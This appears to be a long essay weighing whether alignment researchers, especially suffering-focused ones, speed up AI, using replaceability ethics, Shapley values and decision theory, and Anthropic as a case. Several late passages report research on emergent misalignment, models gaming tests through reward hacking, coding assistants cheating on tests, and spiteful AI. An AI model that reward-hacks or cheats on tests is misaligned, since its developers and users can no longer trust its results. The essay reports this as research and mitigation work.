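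Karnofsky's view changed for similar reasons. In mid-2022 he worried a lot about a careful lab speeding up the field. By 2023, ChatGPT had already drawn attention and money to the field, so he thought one more competitor would speed it up much less, though he remained ambivalent. At least one later competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, seems not to have been prompted by Anthropic's products, since it dates from March 2023, just before the first public release of Claude.

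### Without a safety movement at all

Anthropic, and in part OpenAI, grew out of a wider movement of people worried about AI. A forum writer has imagined a history in which this movement never existed. In that history, without decades of discussion, AI turning against people remains science fiction. Engineers still find that having a model write out its reasoning improves its answers, but they treat this as a clever trick that works better with larger models. They fix mistakes with more tests, and few people take seriously the idea that a chatbot released in 2025 is really reasoning.

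In this history, nobody designs language models with general AI in mind, which may slow progress. It also means nobody designs them to be safe as they become more powerful. So the movement may have sped up AI and still reduced the danger.

A commenter doubted that history would have differed so much, suggesting that Replika, which sells AI companions, might have discovered large language models by itself. The commenter reasoned that users would have wanted their companions to write essays and check homework, and that Replika would have had to keep scaling up its models to satisfy them. The writer answered that Replika's early designs didn't scale well, and that the company soon replaced them with one based on OpenAI's GPT-2. We therefore can't tell from Replika's history what it would have done without OpenAI.

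The commenter raised the same difficulty about the movement's ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to start the movement, might have been hard to replace. But almost everyone capable of discovering the risks of AI independently had probably come across his arguments already, so nobody knows how many would have discovered those risks without him. This resembles, on a larger scale, Habryka's problem of finding RLHF teams with no link to Christiano.

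An imagined history is very weak evidence about dates. Google's researchers invented the transformer without any connection to alignment, and a company looking for a better product could have built on it. Still, a whole movement could plausibly have shifted the arrival of powerful AI by years, because it helped create several of the companies that would otherwise count as each other's replacements. Dividing those years by the number of members would not give an estimate of one member's effect.

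### Carlsmith's view of Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that he considers the company good for the world in expectation. He thinks that its marginal effect on the AI race and on timelines is harmful, but that a leading AI company can do valuable things that others can't do as easily, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. These include doing alignment research on the most advanced models and publishing the results, demonstrating frightening behaviour in its own systems, and supporting the right kinds of regulation. When he imagines the AI industry with and without Anthropic, he feels worse about the version without it.

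Carlsmith gives no number of days for the acceleration, and says he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like. He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things that would badly damage its business. A six-week delay is some evidence that it will accept a loss to its business for safety, but that loss is fairly small compared with serious damage. Carlsmith was about to start work there, as he makes very clear, so he had some reason to want a favourable answer. One reader found his list of objections to Anthropic stronger than his replies to them.

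Some of the benefits may be measurable in the same units as the harm. Suppose Anthropic's support raises the chance of a law requiring a 60- to 90-day wait by ten percentage points. Lifland's figures then imply an expected delay of about six days for fully automated AI research and 11–15 days for the automation of white-collar work, several times the delay from the six-week postponement. A company's political influence could therefore delay AI by more than its products speed it up. However, the ten-point figure is invented, and a company might equally weaken a law.

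Carlsmith's most important caveat, made in a footnote, is that a proper picture of the world without Anthropic has to include what all of its current staff would be doing instead. If most of them would be training models at OpenAI or Google, Anthropic's existence adds few capabilities researchers to the field and affects timelines through extra competition and investment. If many of them would never have gone into capabilities work, the company has also added their labour.

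The same applies to Anthropic's safety staff. Carlsmith worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and gives this as a reason why simply imagining the world without the company may mislead. Without Anthropic, some of its alignment researchers might be advising governments, running independent research groups, or making a less careful company somewhat more careful. So Anthropic's existence can't be credited with all the work they do there. How much it can be credited with depends on whether they could have done the work elsewhere, and research on the most advanced models would have been hard without a job at some company that builds them.

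People can also count too much against the company. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers helped accelerate AI in the past, and gives Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example. But Amodei did that work at OpenAI and would have done it even if nobody had founded Anthropic, so it belongs in an estimate of his effect, not the company's.

Carlsmith doesn't think that showing Anthropic does more harm than good would settle whether someone should work there. A new employee normally strengthens whatever the company is already doing, but an alignment researcher's own work may have better effects than the company as a whole. He leaves open how much the researcher should also consider similar people making the same choice.

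He is much less forgiving about the technology. He thinks so little is known about building superintelligence safely that the only good justification for trying is that someone else might build it anyway. The defence of Anthropic therefore depends on how much the company has sped things up. If other companies would get there within a few months, Anthropic has sped things up by at most a few months and can plausibly say that the world would have faced the danger regardless. If they would need many more years without Anthropic's methods and competition, the acceleration is large and Anthropic can't use that defence.

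## Responsibility when many people could each do the work

Philosophers were arguing about the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will" long before anyone used it to defend an AI company. People who use it are predicting that others would do the work, and they usually assume that if the prediction is right, it isn't wrong to do the work themselves.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that if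 he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will probably do the research faster.

A utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone's happiness, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this was wrong. He objected that utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so what George must do with his life depends on the keener chemist's plans.

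A utilitarian might try to meet this objection by counting George's misery in the job as a reason against taking it. Williams thought this missed the point, because George's revulsion expresses his belief that the work is wrong. George could treat it as a mere unpleasant feeling, to be weighed against his salary, only if he had already given up that belief.

In Williams's other example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives but will free 19 if a traveller called Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposed that Jim probably should do it, though he didn't think this was obvious. Both George and Jim know that someone else will act if they refuse, yet Williams gives them different answers. So on his view, that fact can't by itself settle whether someone should refuse.

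An alignment researcher might be in George's position if she thinks nobody should be building superintelligence yet, and an AI company offers her a job that would otherwise go to someone less careful. To find out whether taking it would speed up AI, she has to compare herself with the runner-up. But even if she would speed up AI no more than the runner-up would, she may still think it wrong to take part.

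### MacAskill on harmful jobs

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gives much more weight to the comparison with the runner-up. William MacAskill, who founded 80,000 Hours with Todd, argues that it is often better to take a morally controversial job and give away much of the salary than to take a harmless job that pays less. For example, Sophie could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company. If she refuses, someone else will do the job and the company will emit about as much carbon dioxide. She therefore makes nobody worse off by taking the job, and her donations make some people better off. MacAskill argues that if the world's poorest people understood the situation, every one of them would ask her to take the job.

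The argument applies fairly well to an alignment researcher who would speed up AI no more than her replacement would. But she may well speed it up more, since the person who gets the offer is usually better at the job than the runner-up.

Taking some jobs also changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat makes different trades from the ones her replacement would have made, so she harms some people who would otherwise have been unharmed. MacAskill thinks her choice can still be right if the harm is an unintended side effect and she does less of it than her replacement would. If she does as much harm or more, he thinks the good she does must far outweigh it, and he wouldn't, for example, accept the deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others.

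MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described a problem with this strategy in a 1975 paper (published in Polish in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). A scientist who takes a weapons job in order to work as slowly as he can without being fired has to deceive people constantly, and may find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life. An alignment researcher has less need to deceive people, because she can often choose projects that do little to advance AI capabilities and say openly why.

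MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but thinks many people's situations are different. Some have no deep commitment against the job, and others have one that is based on a mistake. A climate campaigner may refuse to work for an oil company because people who work there usually harm the climate. MacAskill thinks that if she could help the climate by working there and donating her salary, her deeper commitment to helping the climate is a reason to take the job. Friedrich Engels, for example, hated working for a capitalist firm but did so to fund Karl Marx's research.

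The replaceability argument is a good reply to a researcher whose only objection to alignment work is that it speeds up AI. If AI would arrive just as soon without her, she has no reason left to refuse. But the argument doesn't answer someone who refuses to help build a technology she thinks could kill everyone, because her objection doesn't depend on whether her work changes when AI arrives.

### Harms too small to notice

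Glover distinguishes two ways in which one person's act can seem to make no difference. In an election, a vote has no effect on the result unless it changes who wins. But if someone leaves a heater on during a power shortage, the whole community may lose electricity for a hundredth of a second longer. This effect is real, though too small for anyone to notice, and it grows as more people do the same.

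Glover argues that effects too small to notice still count. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral doubts, and each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. Each plate holds 100 beans, so the villagers lose their lunch again, but each bandit can tell himself that he has harmed nobody because no one would miss a single bean. Glover concludes that if 100 such acts together do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it.

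Alignment research that brings powerful AI forward by three and a half minutes is like one of these beans. Nobody would notice the difference, but it could still matter. In 2009, malaria killed about five people every three and a half minutes.

Glover's fractions work only if each act adds about as much as the others. *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft by Parfit (1988), considers a case in which the acts may not add equally. Wounded men lie in the desert, and many people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will go out to them. Each pint gives every man a little more to drink until the cart is full, after which any further pint only makes it overflow. In other cases, each extra contribution might do a little less than the one before.

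Most alignment research seems to be like this last kind of case. In a field of 3,000 researchers, an equal share of a year's progress is 175 minutes, but with the illustrative elasticity of 0.4, one more average capabilities researcher adds only 70 minutes. A researcher therefore overestimates her effect on the date if she assumes it equals her share of the field's progress.

### Harms that would happen anyway

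A method that several teams are about to discover is more like the full cart. In Parfit's main example of an overdetermined harm, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot changes when he dies, so it is hard to explain in terms of consequences what either man did wrong.

In his earlier book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had answered that each man acts wrongly because the two together kill him, and had called it a mistake to consider only the effects of one's own act. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, notes that Parfit based this claim mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harms. In the 1988 draft, Parfit wrote that the mistake had been his own. He now thought that, given all the facts, the men act wrongly together but neither does so individually, though each is still to blame if he had reason to believe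 that his shot would shorten Parfit's life.

*Overdetermination and Obligation* instead argues that such acts are wrong because of the intentions behind them. On this view, a researcher who regrets that her safety method is commercially useful may be less to blame than one who hoped to speed AI up, even if they have the same effect on when advanced AI arrives.

Parfit's draft also gives a useful way to think about abstention. He pictures outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. Sometimes a group is in a flat valley, where nobody can reach higher ground alone but nobody loses anything by trying, so even a slight chance that enough others will move is a reason to move. At other times the group is on a low peak, where anyone who moves alone makes things worse, even though the group could reach a higher peak together.

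A researcher considering leaving alignment work is usually in a position where leaving alone would make things worse, even if many researchers leaving together could make them better. If she leaves, the field loses whatever she would have contributed to safety, and advanced AI may arrive no later unless others leave too. Leaving is justified only if the chance that others will also leave is large enough to make up for that loss.

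People often respond to such reasoning by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doesn't think this helps, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be bad if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but it would do little harm if scientists took such jobs only when an equally qualified person would otherwise have taken them.

Glover thinks the side effects are a better reason to refuse. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do something more useful, and his refusal may make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough, especially for someone like George, who has a family to support and few other prospects.

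### The chance of tipping the balance

Another reply is that an act which probably makes no difference may still have a small chance of making a large one. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers cases where an act does no harm by itself but many such acts together do a lot. If the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, nobody in these cases seems to do anything wrong. Kagan's solution is to judge each act by its expected consequences.

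Suppose an AI company starts an extra training run for every 20 commercially useful results that its researchers produce. Only the twentieth result triggers the run. A researcher who doesn't know how many results there have been has a 1-in-20 chance of producing the one that does, so the expected effect of her result is a twentieth of a run, which is also the average effect of a result.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this reply. The expected effect of an act can be much smaller than the average effect, particularly if there is slack in the system. If the company in the example is short of chips and has 35 useful results waiting, the next run will start when the chips arrive, whether there are 35 results or 36. A researcher who knows this should put her chance of triggering a run far below 1 in 20.

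Nefsky describes arguments like Kagan's as denying that the individual act really makes no difference. She objects that some harms have no precise trigger. If many small changes gradually turn a mild pain into a severe one, there may be no single change that makes it severe. Someone who accepts this needs another reason to object to the small changes, such as Glover's idea that each act causes a fraction of the harm.

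The arrival date of powerful AI can shift by minutes, so a researcher can affect it without triggering anything. Kagan's reasoning is more useful for deciding whether a few minutes matter. Suppose the world will find a way to prevent an AI catastrophe at some unknown moment in the next ten years, with every moment equally likely. Bringing powerful AI forward by three and a half minutes then has about a 1-in-1.5-million chance of making it arrive just before the solution instead of just after. That chance is very small, but the catastrophe could kill everyone alive.

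### Three teams and one method

Suppose three teams independently develop the same method, which brings powerful AI forward by 12 months. If any one team had stopped, the other two would have produced the method just as soon, so each team's counterfactual effect is zero. But if all three had stopped, AI would have arrived 12 months later.

Individual effects can also add up to more than the total, as with the two founders who each had a counterfactual impact equal to their whole company. Some people avoid this by dividing the result among those who produced it. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, calls this the "share-of-the-total" view, under which two friends who save 100 lives together get credit for 50 each. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a more careful way of dividing a result when people contribute different amounts. If the teams joined one at a time,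 each could be credited with whatever it added when it joined. A team's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all the orders in which the teams could join.

Three teams can join in six orders. Whichever joins first adds 12 months and the others add nothing. Each team comes first in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 12 × 2/6, or four months. For *n* teams, the general formula for team *i* is

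*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include *i*. |*S*| is the number of teams in the group, and *v*(*S*) is what that group would achieve alone.

Shapley values always add up to the total. Teams that would add the same to every group get equal values, and a team that would never add anything gets zero. If the teams work on two separate projects, each team's values for the two can be added together. Shapley proved that no other rule has all these properties.

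Still, the Shapley value is not a good guide to whether a team should stop. In the table below, all three teams are working on the method, and the rows differ in how many teams are needed to produce it.

| Teams needed | Delay if one team stops | Shapley value of each team |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 0 months | 4 months |
| Two | 0 months | 4 months |
| Three | 12 months | 4 months |

The Shapley value is four months in every row, but one team stopping would delay AI by a year in the last row and not at all in the others. A team deciding whether to stop needs to know which row describes its situation.

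Parfit used two imaginary rescues to show that dividing the number of lives saved among the rescuers can lead people to make bad choices. In the first, it takes four people to save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to step in if any of them leaves. One of the four could save ten other people on her own. If she compares those ten with her share of the miners, which is 25, she will stay, and the ten will die even though the miners would have been saved without her. Her Shapley value is 20 lives because there are five possible rescuers, and using it leads to the same mistake. In the second rescue, nobody can replace her, and she could save 50 people elsewhere. Her share and her Shapley value are now both 25, so she will leave to save the 50, and the 100 miners will die.

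The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit, blame or a reward after the work is finished. It could also help a funder who wanted to pay all three teams to stop and needed a fair way to split the money.

The Shapley value can guide a team's choice in one special case. It equals the team's expected effect if the team thinks it equally likely that none, one or two of the other teams will go ahead. The team then has a one-in-three chance of being alone, so its expected effect is a third of 12 months, or four months. A team that knows more than this should use what it knows. If each of the other two teams independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that both fail is 25%, and a team certain to succeed brings AI forward by three months in expectation. If each has a 90% chance, it brings AI forward by less than four days in expectation.

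Counting benefits and harms in the same way is also important. A critic of MacAskill on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog points out that people in finance can feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their money while sharing responsibility for the harm they do in earning it. An alignment researcher would do the same if she claimed the whole benefit of a safety method but only a third of the acceleration it caused.

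### When similar people decide alike

So far, the other teams' choices have not depended on what one team decides. But suppose the leaders of the three teams studied together, have read the same arguments and face much the same facts. If one decides to stop, the others have probably found the same reasons convincing, even if they never discuss it.

Decision theorists disagree about whether she should take this into account. Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what her choice causes, so she should ignore this. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Under functional decision theory, she should choose as if she were determining the result of the reasoning that all three leaders use.

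The difference can be large. Suppose the chance that both other teams will stop is ordinarily 1%, but 10% given that hers does. If she goes ahead, the method arrives on time whatever the others do. If she stops, the expected delay is less than four days under causal decision theory, but more than five weeks under evidential decision theory.

Carlsmith discusses this kind of argument in a footnote about whether Anthropic should shut itself down. If the AI race is like a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they all held back, perhaps each company should do what it wants all of them to do. He answers that some current and potential competitors seem determined to charge ahead regardless of what others do. Their choices aren't correlated with those of a company that would stop for the sake of safety.

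This is a strong reply when one team is enough to keep AI on schedule. If one of the three teams would go ahead regardless, the other two could reason identically and stop together without delaying AI. The reply also applies to George. His rival for the job has no scruples, so George's refusal is no evidence that the rival will refuse too.

The reply is weaker if those who would race regardless are slower. Suppose all three teams reason alike, but a fourth would go ahead anyway and finish five months after them. If the three stop, AI arrives five months later rather than 12. That is still much longer than the delay any one of them could cause by stopping alone.

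It is weaker again when the effects are separate and add up. If 50 alignment researchers reason alike and each speeds up AI by three and a half minutes a year, together they speed it up by almost three hours a year, even if thousands of other people keep advancing AI quickly. The joint effect may be somewhat larger, since 50 people are harder to replace than one, but it is still only a few hours. It would be less for a smaller group, such as suffering-focused researchers who might all abstain for the same reasons.

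Correlation multiplies the benefits of alignment research as well as the harms. If 50 researchers leave together, the field loses the safety work of all 50. When both effects add up, the ratio between them is the same for 50 people as for one, so correlation gives them no new reason to leave. It can change the decision if others would still cause the harm when one team stops, but wouldn't replace the benefits. For example, several careful teams might be about to develop the same profitable method while each also does safety work that nobody else would do. If one team stops, the field loses that team's safety work and AI isn't delayed, but if they all stop, the field loses more safety work and AI may be delayed by months.

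Carlsmith mentions that some decision theories might tell people to follow the policy the racers would adopt if they had better views, but he finds this less natural. Following that policy also seems dangerous, because someone who stops on the grounds that the racers should stop too may leave the work to them. Parfit warned in his draft that ignoring what other people will actually do can be disastrous.

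Researchers who can talk to each other can make an agreement instead of relying on the correlation between their decisions. The leaders of the three teams could agree that each will stop only if the others do, and check that they have. Then no leader would have to give up her work for nothing, and one who reasons quite differently from the others could still join.

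## Whether suffering-focused abstention changes timing or only influence

If all the suffering-focused people who might do alignment research agreed to stay out of it, the delay to powerful AI would depend mainly on their number, which is small.

### How long the delay would be

If 30 people abstain for five years, the alignment field loses 150 researcher-years. If each researcher-year would have brought powerful AI 3.5 minutes closer, the illustrative figure for an alignment researcher, their abstention delays it by about nine hours. At 70 minutes per researcher-year, the figure for an average capabilities researcher whom nobody would replace, the delay is about seven days.

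Two of the main s-risk organisations together employ fewer than thirty people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page listed nine staff in November 2026, six of them researchers, along with four research affiliates. Four of the researchers run experiments on language models. The other two do conceptual work, which is unlikely to help a company improve its products. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page lists seven people, including a consultant and a part-time worker.

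People with similar views also work elsewhere, and nobody seems to have counted them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's summer fellowships, which took 65 people from 2020 to 2026, give a rough idea of the size of this wider group. Some fellows may not have suffering-focused views, and some leave the field, such as Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a 2021 fellow who later quit AI safety.

| Who abstains for five years | People | Delay at 3.5 minutes | Delay at 70 minutes |
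|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Center on Long-Term Risk, experimental researchers | 4 | 1.2 hours | 23 hours |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, all researchers | 6 | 1.8 hours | 35 hours |
| All staff of both organisations | 16 | 4.7 hours | 3.9 days |
| Illustrative group | 30 | 8.8 hours | 7.3 days |
| Summer fellows, 2020–2026 | 65 | 19 hours | 15.8 days |

These figures assume that the number of AI researchers stays the same. If it doubles every year, the later years of abstention add much less delay, and the total from 30 people falls from about nine hours to about three and a half. The delay could also be longer, because 30 people who leave together are harder to replace than one. If nobody replaced any of them, the nine hours would double.

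One exceptional person in a group of 30 could matter more than the other 29 combined. A researcher who contributed 100 times as much as the average capabilities researcher would bring AI forward by nearly five days for each year she worked, so five years without her would delay it by more than three weeks. A group average is therefore a poor guide for someone who might invent a method that every company adopts.

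People from these circles may also have affected timing through money. Jonas Vollmer, who co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, later co-founded Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that makes grants and investments. Under its earlier name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, it joined the $124 million funding round that Anthropic announced in 2021, and the next one. If it put in $10 million that no other investor would have supplied, it added the equivalent of 26 minutes of the industry's spending at $200 billion a year, the low end of Habryka's figure for AI spending in 2023. With an elasticity of 0.4, that brings AI forward by about ten minutes, as much as three years of one alignment researcher's work. The real effect could be much larger, because the money helped a future leader get started, or zero, if someone else would have invested instead.

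### What the safety field would lose

A 2025 estimate put about 600 people in full-time technical AI safety research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses many researchers at universities. It probably also undercounts safety staff at companies. It lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, while a later report put the company's safety team at roughly 200, though that report probably defined safety more broadly. Even so, the field is small, and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

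Thirty abstainers would be 5% of the 600 technical safety researchers, but their number equals only 1% of the 3,000 capabilities researchers in the illustrative field. Their abstention also affects safety more because all their work advances safety, while only a tenth of it is assumed to spill over into capabilities. If safety research has the same elasticity as capabilities research and others would do half of the abstainers' work, five years of abstention sets the safety field back about 18 days. AI is delayed by nine hours, so the safety field loses about 50 times as much time as the world gains. If the safety field has 2,000 people, it loses five and a half days, still about 15 times the delay.

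These 18 days are an average over all safety research, and a suffering-focused person may not value all of it. If she thinks successful alignment would cause more suffering, she may count the lost progress as a benefit, but a small one, because other people will continue the research.

Companies can also change the size of the field much more than these abstainers can. The technical employees Anthropic is moving out of capabilities work outnumber the staff of the two s-risk organisations by at least six to one. Suffering-focused researchers could mainly add different priorities to a field of this size.

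### Who does the work instead

When someone abstains from general alignment research, another person will often take the job. By one estimate, AI safety research fellowships were due to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical safety researchers in the 2025 count. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so if a junior researcher turns down a place, plenty of others want it. Senior researchers who can work without supervision and train others are much scarcer. A senior researcher who abstains may therefore be hard to replace, and the juniors she would have supervised may not find places.

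The replacement will probably have different priorities. If suffering-focused people make up 5% of the candidates, the job has a 95% chance of going to someone who isn't suffering-focused. Suppose each of the 30 would have spent a tenth of her time on s-risks and her replacement would have spent none. If all 30 abstain, s-risk research loses 15 person-years over five years. The two organisations have about ten researchers, some part-time, who produce at most 50 person-years of work in the same period. The 30 could have added at least 30% to that total without leaving their ordinary jobs.

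This assumes that their employers would let them, and many jobs don't allow that much freedom. A researcher who spends all her time on assigned projects adds nothing to s-risk research, though she may still influence the people around her. A participant in the forum discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked* bet that capabilities researchers would take safety more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried about it. The participant also thought it useful for safety researchers to know what the leading companies are doing, even if they can't change it. Both suggestions are plausible, but the participant gave no evidence for either.

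Some jobs carry much more influence than others. Carlsmith, for instance, joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude and the constitution that describes it. If a suffering-focused person turned down a job like this, AI would arrive at almost exactly the same time, but a widely used model might treat questions about suffering differently.

Critics of the AI companies also think the values of the companies' staff matter. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at these companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. A suffering-focused person has her own reason to worry, since trying to create vast numbers of happy minds might create many miserable ones. If she stays away from these companies, she leaves the decision to people who worry less about this. However, someone who shares Hendrycks's concern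 might not want her there either, because some suffering-focused views also give human survival less weight than most people do.

### Whether these researchers have influenced others

The Center on Long-Term Risk said in its *2025 Plans* that many promising technical measures against s-risks have to go through the AI safety community, the leading AI companies and government safety institutes. It therefore made relationships with these groups its main focus for the year.

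The Center on Long-Term Risk had some success with research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave maliciously in general. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the group helped with the original paper, then showed that training a model on examples of reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task, can have the same effect. In another case study, emergent misalignment appeared even though the training data contained no misaligned behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others did follow-up work.

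The group chose this topic partly because of its values, since it considers malicious AI personas an especially worrying kind of alignment failure for s-risks. This is fairly good evidence that a few people with unusual priorities can affect what much larger teams study. But the evidence comes from an organisation that was trying to raise $400,000 and had reason to present its work favourably. It also doesn't show how much later others would have found the effect, particularly as the first paper was a collaboration.

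In another case, others were clearly close behind. The Center on Long-Term Risk led work on inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for an undesirable behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. Anthropic was working on the same technique at the time, and found that it helped prevent reward hacking and the misalignment that follows from it. Companies would probably have had the technique almost as soon without the Center's work. The technique is also commercially useful, because customers don't want a programming assistant that cheats on its tests. The suffering-focused researchers were therefore doing ordinary alignment research, which others could have done and which also helped make commercial products better.

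Money has helped build the field of cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate and avoid conflict. The forum entry *Polaris Ventures*, named after the foundation now called Macroscopic Ventures, records a commitment of $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation in May 2021. That September, Polaris committed another $3 million to help Carnegie Mellon University set up a laboratory on the subject. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk from 2016 to 2018, became the laboratory's assistant director. The Cooperative AI Foundation has in turn given a grant for the Center's research on spite in AI systems.

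People and money from the s-risk community therefore helped to build a research field that extends well beyond that community. It is harder to say how much of this depended on suffering-focused values. According to a later version of the entry *Macroscopic Ventures*, the foundation aims to reduce existential risks from conflict and misuse and to improve AI welfare, goals that people with many different moral views can support. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had set out an agenda for cooperative AI in 2020, before the $15 million commitment, so the field would probably have existed without that money, though on a smaller scale.

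Former staff can also have influence elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, once the Center on Long-Term Risk's lead researcher, went on to lead the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts people now use to judge pauses by AI companies. But his forecasting is mostly about when powerful AI arrives and who controls it, so it is weak evidence that concern about suffering has spread.

### Research that few others would do

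The work most specific to s-risks has had less visible influence so far, but others are less likely to do it. One example is the study of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AIs bargain that leave no party worse off than it would otherwise have been. Two AI systems heading for a destructive conflict might agree in advance to divide the disputed resources as the conflict would have divided them, without the destruction. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun drafting policies on this for AI companies. It has also tested whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other situations.

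A company has little commercial reason to do this research before its AIs negotiate over something important, and so few people work on it that losing one or two could delay a result by years. The research probably advances capabilities less than work on reward hacking does, although a company might want an AI that bargains well. The Center also keeps much of its strategic research private, which further limits any contribution to capabilities but somewhat reduces the Center's influence.

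Abstaining from s-risk research to delay AI would give up far more than it gains. If s-risk research has a tenth of the spillover of general alignment research and nobody would replace the researcher, a year of it brings AI forward by 42 seconds. Abstaining would remove about a tenth of the field's researchers.

Some s-risk researchers are still replaceable. The Center on Long-Term Risk received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship and took only four people, partly so that each would get good supervision. If one of them had declined, another applicant who wanted to work on s-risks would probably have taken the place. As in the wider field, supervisors are harder to replace than beginners. For example, the Center's executive director and research director both left during 2025, and it cut back its community building after staff departures.

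A suffering-focused person choosing between general alignment research and s-risk research can therefore mostly ignore her effect on AI timelines. S-risk research is probably the better choice if she could lead a neglected project there but would be one of hundreds of applicants for an alignment job. Alignment research may be better if she can get a post with unusual freedom or influence and an s-risk organisation already has good applicants.

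### Abstaining in public

People may abstain to send a message. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The resignation set off a broad discussion about AI safety, according to Deutscher (2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*).

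Even a tiny chance that a signal like this succeeds can matter more than the direct effect on timing. If a lasting 14-day wait before using new models would delay fully automated AI research by two weeks, as Lifland estimates, a resignation that raised the chance of such a wait by 1 in 5,800 would add an expected 3.5 minutes of delay, as much as a year of abstaining. Nobody knows whether Coxon's resignation had even this much effect. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay less than three months later, but that doesn't show that the resignation contributed to it.

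Coxon could send this signal because he had worked at Anthropic. A person who never applies for a job sends no signal unless she explains her decision publicly, and even then journalists have less reason to report it. Signalling is therefore a stronger argument for open refusal, or for joining and being willing to resign, than for quiet abstention. Never joining does make a person's advice to stop look more sincere, since someone who builds advanced AI while campaigning against it can easily seem hypocritical. But Hubinger's reply shows that employees can publicly criticise their company's preparations.

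Abstention could also be part of a wider refusal, but the refusal would have to include capabilities researchers to slow AI much. If all 600 technical safety researchers stopped for a year, they would delay AI by a day and a half, at 3.5 minutes each, or by about three days if nobody replaced them. The safety field would lose nearly a whole year. If 30 abstaining alignment researchers persuaded just three capabilities researchers to stop for the same five years, and nobody replaced those three, the three would cause twice as much delay as the 30. Anyone who abstains to start a wider refusal should therefore judge it by how many capabilities researchers it is likely to attract, and whether she could persuade more of them by working alongside them.

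### Abstention as something to trade

Suffering-focused people might also offer to abstain in return for something else. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses exchanges that people can make because their moral views differ. For example, a meat-eater who cares most about poverty could become a vegetarian if a vegetarian promised to give money to the poor. Each gives up something they consider less important for something they consider more important.

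A promise to abstain from alignment research would interest someone who wants AI to arrive later, but its value to them depends on what the same delay would cost elsewhere. An alignment researcher who abstains for a year delays AI by 3.5 minutes, while persuading a capabilities researcher to leave for a year delays it by 35 minutes, even if others do half of that researcher's work. Someone who cares only about delay should therefore offer the alignment researcher at most a tenth of what they would offer the capabilities researcher.

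Ord points out that moral trade also requires trust. The buyer has to believe that the other person will keep her promise and wouldn't have done the same thing without it. The second condition is a serious problem here because someone who already thinks alignment research is wrong, and has said so, would probably abstain anyway, so she has little to sell. The buyer also needs to know that the job won't go to the next applicant.

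Most people who might trade with suffering reducers want alignment to succeed, so they would rather offer them something to join the field than to stay out. On the same assumptions as before, one more alignment researcher gives the safety field about three hours of extra progress a year, which is 50 times the 3.5 minutes gained by abstaining. In return for joining, a suffering reducer could ask her colleagues to add a backup goal to their systems, or to test whether their training methods make AIs spiteful. Either request would take little extra effort if it fit into work they were already doing.

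Threatening to abstain unless others agree would be a worse way to bargain. The threat would have some force, because the alignment team would lose the same three hours, but it could damage the trust that later cooperation depends on. If the team can easily hire someone else, the threat would have little force.

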